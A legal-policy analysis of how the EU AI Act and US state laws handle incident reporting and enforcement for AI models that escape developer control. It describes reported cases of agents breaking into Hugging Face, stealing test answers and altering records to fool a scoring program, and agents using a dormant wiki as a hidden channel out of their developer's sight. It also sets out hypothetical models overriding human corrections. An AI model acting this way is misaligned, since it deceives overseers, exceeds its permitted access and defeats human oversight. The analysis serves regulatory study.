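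Arden would have to send the AI Office its own report if Plover's behaviour led to the man's injury. But neither the hospital nor the tool's provider has to tell Arden what happened. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) finds a similar gap for models without systemic risk. Providers of these models have no duty to monitor them after release, and they and companies further down the supply chain do not have to share information about serious incidents with one another.

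If the hospital were in Los Angeles, Arden might have to report the event to California, because the man suffered a bodily injury. Whether it had to would depend on why the tool ignored the nurse. If Plover received her correction and disregarded it, Arden could be said to have lost control of a frontier model. If the tool's software never passed the correction on, the fault was not in Plover. If the same fault were present in 30 other emergency departments, the risk of death could be imminent, and Arden would have 24 hours to report it.

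### Hugging Face under state law

Arnold and Llerena argued in July 2026 that California's law arguably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and that the laws in New York and Illinois would not have required it either. Because nobody was hurt, only the deception clause could have made a report mandatory.

One disputed element is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought they might have, because the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

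The altered records that Wijk and colleagues later found strengthen the case that the agents' conduct was deceptive. OpenAI could reply that the agents meant to fool a scoring program rather than its staff, but this reply is weak because the program was one of the company's own controls.

It is easier to show that the deception took place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were being tested on whether they could exploit weaknesses in software, not on whether they would deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. The distinction matters because a laboratory that deliberately elicits deception in a test has learned what it set out to learn and has no emergency to report.

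Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. The attack caused little financial damage and no injuries, so it fell far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it. They accept that better hacking skills make an agent's actions potentially more harmful, but the same is true of most improvements in AI.

California decided that the attack did not meet the threshold. One could argue that it did, because agents that can break into Hugging Face without their developer noticing for days might do the same to a hospital network, where people could die.

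The word "increased" is also a problem because the law doesn't say what to measure the increase from. A company that already considered its model very dangerous could claim that the attack only confirmed this, while one that had assumed its model was harmless would have to admit an increase. The clause therefore tends to favor companies that judged their models dangerous but didn't act on that judgment.

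Arnold and Llerena also object, more broadly, that a company needs a full investigation to decide whether these elements are present, although a report is meant to start one. This seems right, because an engineer who finds an agent on an outside server can tell that it shouldn't be there, but not whether it has "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

### Hugging Face under EU law

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient. Fischer and Presta are less sure that OpenAI had to report the incident, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms in Article 3(49).

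The strongest argument for a duty to report is that the Commission's guidelines for model providers count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The agents collected passwords and access keys and spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, which would ordinarily count as a serious breach. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 3(49) lists four harms without mentioning cybersecurity. A court could decide that the Commission had added a harm the article does not cover.

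Without the guidelines, someone would have to fit the breach under one of the listed harms. Harm to property would be difficult to show, since a company can replace stolen passwords and keep using its servers. The breach could count as a violation of fundamental rights if the agents had read many people's personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But according to Fischer and Presta, most reported attacks by rogue agents did not expose personal data.

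By signing the Code, OpenAI accepted a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It could hardly claim to follow the Code while treating such a breach as unreportable, so it has a weaker case for not reporting one than a company that hasn't signed.

Causation is less disputed for this attack but could become harder to prove. If any 50 of the roughly 700 agents involved could have broken in without the others, no single agent was necessary. A test based on whether the harm would have happened without one particular system would then rule out every agent as a cause. It is sensible to treat the agents as one system, since one company ran them in one test.

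That answer fails when the agents belong to different companies. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming a single system and a single event. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another until prices rose, without any agreement to raise them. They want the guidance to recognise that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour.

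Finally, OpenAI can argue that its research model was never on the EU market. The Huxiu commentary discussed earlier, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), counts incident reporting among the duties that apply only to models on that market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, maintain that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, and that the Commission denies this. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission can at least point to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on sale. But the next group of agents might run entirely on an unreleased model and leave its test environment without breaking into anything.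 OpenAI would then have a good argument that the model was not on the market and that the event caused no harm, even if the loss of control was worse.

### The German wiki

Another incident reported to the European Commission in 2026 comes close to this case. In the spring, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report.

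In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds that none of the harms in Article 3(49) clearly applies. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and no published account describes an infringement of fundamental rights.

Harm to property is the only harm open to much argument. A wiki filled with 18,000 machine-written posts may no longer serve its purpose, which is the test in the Commission's draft for high-risk systems. But nobody was using this wiki, and its operator could probably delete the posts or restore an old copy. It would be odd for the duty to report a loss of control to depend on how often a website is backed up.

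The Code's five-day deadline applies only if the agents committed a serious cybersecurity breach. They may have committed one if they got around a login or took over an administrator's account. If anyone could edit the wiki, the agents only used an open website in a way that nobody wanted.

The deception clause in the state laws doesn't clearly apply either. A hidden message channel can help agents subvert their developer's monitoring, and these agents used one for two months. But they may have chosen the wiki only because it was available, without trying to mislead anyone. A regulator would also have to show that the posts demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult because the 18,000 messages were harmless.

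Yet the wiki is probably more informative about loss of control than the hospital injury, since the triage tool could have failed because of an ordinary software bug. On the wiki, many agents communicated for weeks where their developer wasn't looking, which is a step towards the coordination seen at Hugging Face. The law ranks the hospital injury above the wiki because it ranks events by the damage they cause.

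It is also unclear when OpenAI filed its report, because the Commission has not disclosed when it arrived. According to The Next Web, Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. OpenAI may have met even the five-day deadline if it filed as soon as its leadership knew, but if it waited until the story was public, it missed that deadline, assuming the deadline applied.

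### Incidents that nobody notices

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company doesn't know that an incident has happened. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the activity on the wiki. In Lisbon in November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

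The Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can favour companies that monitor their models poorly. Suppose Arden monitors its agents and discovers a break-in on the first day. It must report by the sixth day. A competitor with poor monitoring learns of a break-in by its own agents from a newspaper, two months after it happened, and has five days from then to report. The competitor can therefore notify the authorities eight weeks later than Arden and still meet the deadline.

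A duty to monitor would reduce this advantage. The Code already requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and its suggested methods include watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use. Hennis points out that a company using this method could have found the wiki. However, companies can choose other methods instead.

Large companies also have to decide whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. OpenAI's missed warning signs showed that a team can know something without its leaders grasping its importance. If the deadline starts only when a senior manager becomes aware, the company gains time whenever staff fail to pass a warning on. Data protection law suggests a better approach, because its deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the breach rather than when it finishes investigating.

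Companies can be slow to report an incident even when they know about it. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

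### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AI Act does not use the term. Under the Code, signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and they may have to reassess their framework or update a Model Report after one. Hennis compares this to a second, lower tier of incident tracking. He says companies track near misses rather than report them, but act legal's summary shows that data on them can also belong in the final report on a serious incident. A near miss that isn't followed by a serious incident doesn't need its own report.

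Arnold and Llerena would instead have companies report model theft and loss of control even if no harm follows. Companies would also report other events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safeguards. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also require one. The wiki would clearly be reportable under these rules. An agency could adjust the categories, because events that are surprising today may soon be familiar.

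Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warns that companies may hide weaknesses if they fear that reporting them will lead to automatic penalties or shutdowns (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where a manufacturer sometimes discovers a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see.

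The Code gives companies a little protection by stating that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but this would not stop a claimant from using the facts in court. A law could protect companies better by reducing penalties for events they report promptly, while keeping full penalties for those they conceal. It shouldn't offer complete immunity, or a company could run careless tests and escape penalties by reporting the results.

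When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident in September, it said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events and promised its own disclosure framework within weeks. The most important feature of such a framework would be a threshold for reporting misalignment that causes no damage, because the law is least clear about these events. But a company can rewrite a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient, and the framework does not bind the company's competitors.

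The Commission's worry about too many reports applies here too. Suppose Arden's agents carry out a million tasks a week and attempt a forbidden action in 1 of every 10,000. Reporting each attempt would produce 100 reports a week, most of them about actions that a safeguard blocked immediately. Arden could instead report the total number of attempts every three months, and report an event separately only if an agent got past a safeguard and reached an outside system, or disabled a tool that monitors it. A short notice within 72 hours would be enough at first, and the details could follow once engineers had stopped the agent.

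## Who enforces the duties

For the most part, one European body enforces the AI Act's rules for models, and national bodies enforce its rules for most systems and the companies that use them. If Plover escapes, Arden reports the escape to the AI Office in Brussels. A job applicant can complain about the French retailer's recruitment tool to a French authority.

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*. Under Article 74, national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. A country can have several such authorities, and the financial supervisor normally oversees a bank's credit-scoring system. Under Article 99, member states write their own penalty rules within the Act's ceilings, so the same breach could cost a company more in one country than in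 another.

### From a request to a fine

The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office can demand documents, have the model evaluated, require the provider to take specific measures and, in extreme cases, have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Providers that do not comply can be fined.

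Suppose the AI Office suspects that Plover evades monitoring more often than Arden's Model Report states. The suspicion might come from a complaint by a company that builds on Plover, or from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can alert the Office to systemic risks, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains.

The Office would normally begin by asking for information. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* allows it to request the documents Arden must keep anyway and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with Arden before making the request.

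The Office can evaluate Plover itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for all the access that Arden's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. It can also make Arden switch off any logging of the tests, which is useful because a company that could read the tests might train its model to pass them.

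The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it looks at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This condition could be hard to apply, since the organisations that know how to test frontier models often learned by working with the companies that make them.

The Commission can next use Article 93 to require Arden to comply with its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal. Read literally, the article requires more evidence to order a better monitor than to take Plover off the market. In practice, the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court without an evaluation.

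*Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Arden's turnover is €3.65 billion, the limit is €109.5 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Arden its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The Commission can fine conduct up to five years old, or older if its investigation has interrupted the five-year period.

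The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company for ignoring the first request or for answering it misleadingly. Before it opens formal proceedings, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where an infringement appears likely at first sight and there is a risk of serious damage. The power to order interim measures may be the most important one for loss of control, because a year-long investigation is of little use against a model that is already spreading. But it helps only if the Act covers the model, which is disputed for models that a company has not released.

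### When the AI Office also supervises a system

The European Union's Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75, moving supervision of some AI systems from the national authorities to the AI Office. The Office alone now supervises a system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. This also applies if the system's developer and the model's developer belong to the same undertaking, so Arden can't change its supervisor by selling its recruitment tool through a subsidiary. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

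There are four exceptions to the rule on systems and models from the same developer. National authorities keep:

- systems related to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, as far as Article 74(6) covers them;
- systems for the administration of justice.

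The exceptions leave sensitive systems with specialists, but Arden could then answer to the AI Office for a recruitment tool and to a national authority for a power-grid management tool, even though both run on Plover. The third exception depends on who provides the system. The AI Office would oversee a Plover-based credit-scoring tool sold by Arden, but the financial supervisor would probably still oversee one that a bank builds on its own model.

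Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. The French retailer therefore remains under French supervision no matter who sells it the tool.

The Omnibus also gave the Office stronger powers over these systems than it has over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The articles on models provide for access to documents and to the model, but not for inspections of this kind. On the most natural reading of a badly worded clause, the Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company submit to an inspection or correct a fault. For Arden, the maximum would be €500,000 a day. For model providers, Article 101 mentions only fines, although the Commission's procedural regulation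 refers to periodic penalties against them when it sets time limits.

The Office can search premises in Dublin over a faulty recruitment tool but, oddly, not over a model that may be escaping its developer's control. This difference matters less than it seems for American companies, because their engineers and servers are mostly outside the Union.

### Information about a model that a national authority cannot inspect

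A national authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, as a last resort, its source code. These may not be enough if the system runs on another company's model, because the system's provider often has access to that model only through an online interface.

Under Article 75(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged, an authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it has made all appropriate efforts but still lacks the information about a model that it needs to finish investigating a high-risk system. The Office must enforce access and pass on the relevant information within 30 days. Under Article 88, the authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers against the model's provider.

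Both routes have limits. The AI Office decides which information is relevant, so the authority may not learn about a weakness that the Office considers unimportant. The article also covers only high-risk systems, so an authority could not rely on it to investigate, for example, whether the provider of an ordinary office agent made clear that the agent was an AI. The 30-day deadline applies to supplying information, but Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a request to take action.

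### Two recruitment tools and an ignored override

Suppose that in March 2028, Arden and the Dutch firm are selling rival recruitment tools, both built on Plover. The French retailer tries both, for different vacancies. With each tool, a recruiter finds a good applicant far down the ranking and moves her onto the interview list. The screen shows the change, but overnight the tool restores its own ranking and sends her a rejection. Both applicants complain.

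| Whose conduct | Arden sells the tool | The Dutch firm sells the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's provider | AI Office, under Articles 75 and 75a | National authority, under Article 74 |
| The retailer | French authority, under Article 74 | French authority, under Article 74 |
| Arden, as provider of Plover | AI Office, under Articles 88 and 91 to 93 | AI Office, under Articles 88 and 91 to 93 |
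| Who can fine the tool's provider | AI Office, under Article 75c | National authority or court, under Article 99 |

The French authority can investigate the retailer but not Arden's tool. For the tool, it has to ask the AI Office to take up the matter, giving its reasons and describing the facts. The Office must then say within four months whether it will use its powers, but it has no deadline for finishing an investigation.

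The two authorities could easily wait for each other. The French authority may want to know whether the tool was faulty before it judges how the retailer behaved. The AI Office may want to know whether the recruiter used the tool correctly before it accuses Arden. Some of the logs it would need are with the retailer, which is under French supervision. The Omnibus requires national authorities to assist the Office, which should keep the cases from stalling completely, but the applicant will have lost the job long before either authority decides.

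A national authority can investigate the Dutch firm's tool directly. The French authority can act because the tool is on the French market, and the Dutch authority may be involved because the firm is based in the Netherlands. Suppose the logs show that the software passed the recruiter's correction to Plover, and that Plover restored the old ranking anyway. The fault would then seem to lie in the model, and only the AI Office can enforce Arden's duties.

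The risk of delay is greater in this case because the national authority and the AI Office each have a defensible reason to wait for the other. The national authority can't tell whether the firm gave Plover bad instructions or Plover ignores corrections in general, so it waits for information from the Office. The Office sees one unfair rejection, which is hardly a systemic risk, and waits for the national authority to rule out a fault in the firm's software.

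The national authority doesn't need to know the cause to protect applicants, though. Article 14 requires the firm to supply a tool that people can oversee effectively, and a tool that reverses a recruiter's decision overnight fails that requirement whatever the cause. The authority can order the firm to correct or withdraw the tool. The retailer must also stop using either tool once it has reason to consider that tool a risk. But if the fault lies in Plover, the other products that run on it will still have the fault until the AI Office acts. The national authority should therefore send the Office its logs as soon as it suspects the model, without waiting for proof.

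### What the AI Office has done so far

When enforcement began, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission took its first formal step on 24 August by requesting information from companies. More than 30 in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to a Commission spokesman cited in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

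Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their duties under Article 55. The title leaves some doubt about how binding the requests were, because under the Omnibus's rules for systems a company may decline to answer a "simple request", though any answer it gives must be correct. Article 101 makes no such distinction for models and allows fines for failing to comply with a request for information, so a company that ignored the August letter would have taken a considerable risk.

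The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described three topics in October: security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape, according to Constantin. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

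On 6 November, the Office sent both companies more specific questions. ECO reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and which models were involved. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security.

In Lisbon a few days later, Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said investigations could follow. Some press reports call the requests themselves an investigation, which they are in the everyday sense. Public accounts up to early December mention no compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine.

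The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers consider this too little. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they urge EU leaders to follow up the requests with every further step, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims, such as how much computing power they used, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

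The second demand seems more urgent. Fining a company for a misleading answer requires someone who can tell that it is misleading. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that only 40 people at the Office work on AI safety, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. The Chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler, and a tip from an engineer could save it months of work.

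### National authorities' readiness

Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, the Omnibus cited delays in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Progress differs between countries, and Spain already has a specialised AI supervisor, AESIA. At the AI Board's meeting in November 2026, member states compared their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices, so at least some have begun the work.

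The postponement gives the slower countries until December 2027 to prepare to enforce the rules on recruitment and credit-scoring systems. But companies must already comply with the bans in Article 5 and the transparency rules in Article 50. In a country without a working authority, someone whose employer illegally uses emotion recognition may have nobody to complain to under the AI Act.

The workload will grow quickly from December 2027, when some deployers of Annex III systems, including public bodies, must start assessing the systems' effects on fundamental rights and notifying the authority of the results. An authority that has only just hired its first staff could receive thousands of these assessments before it has investigated any ignored overrides.

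### Enforcement in the United States

In the United States, the states enforce the laws on frontier models, and no authority has powers like the AI Office's. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers and the public, as well as developers' confidential summaries on internal use. It can pass incident reports on to other authorities but cannot punish anyone. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53.

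The limit of $1 million per violation is low for a large company. If Arden's annual revenue is $4 billion, the fine for one violation would be at most 0.025% of that, compared with up to 3% in the EU. SB 53 also doesn't let either body order a developer to withdraw a model or open it to government testers. The Ziosi report predicts that California will need a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which would help the state check claims it now largely has to take on trust.

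New York's law creates an office for frontier models within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department may know little about model testing at first, but it has long experience examining reluctant companies. Illinois relies more on private auditors. From 2028, these auditors will be able to check a developer's records every year, but they cannot impose penalties. California's Attorney General has no routine way to check developers' records.

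The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices nationwide, has also opened an inquiry into AI companies. It could pursue a company that publicly promised a safeguard it didn't have. However, it does not enforce the state laws, and a company that admits its safeguards are weak has not deceived anyone.

A federal law could still change this arrangement. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden many of the states' requirements for developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of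 November.

The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. But they will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. The state laws will probably stay the main US rules on loss of control for some time.

### Central or national enforcement

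For models, the case for a central authority is strong. Plover is the same model in Lisbon and Helsinki, so 27 authorities would mostly repeat one another's tests, and few could hire people qualified to run them. A small country would also find it hard to stand up to a company with a larger budget than its government. Under the GDPR, many large American technology companies deal mainly with the Irish authority because their European headquarters are in Ireland, and critics have long complained that it decides slowly. Putting the AI Office in charge of all models avoids this dependence on the country where a company has its headquarters.

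But if the only enforcer is slow or cautious, no other authority can act instead. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade, and Help Net Security points out that enforcement could add to existing tensions with American companies. If the Commission wanted to avoid a dispute, it could keep sending questions for a long time. In the United States, New York can act even if California does not. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were already investigating the incidents. However, a company may have to explain the same incident to several authorities, under laws that differ in detail.

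National authorities are better placed than an office in Brussels to supervise deployers. Whether a recruiter has enough time and authority to overrule an AI system's ranking depends on the workplace. An official who speaks the language and knows the country's employment law can find out by visiting. There are also far too many employers, banks and hospitals for one office to supervise.

Systems that run on their developer's own model are the hardest to assign to an authority. Under central supervision, one authority can examine both Arden's tool and Plover, which avoids the worst of the delay in the Dutch firm's case. But although the two applicants suffered the same wrong, only the second can have the tool investigated by an authority in her own country. Central supervision also adds recruitment tools to the work of an office that has too few people to supervise frontier models.

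On balance, the central rule for these systems is defensible if the AI Office has enough staff to apply it, which is currently doubtful. Two changes would help in the meantime. National authorities could have the power to provisionally suspend a system in their own market while the Office considers their request, since an applicant can't wait four months for a first answer. The four-month limit could also apply when an authority asks the Commission to act against a model's provider under Article 88, so that the Dutch firm's case doesn't stall because there is no deadline.
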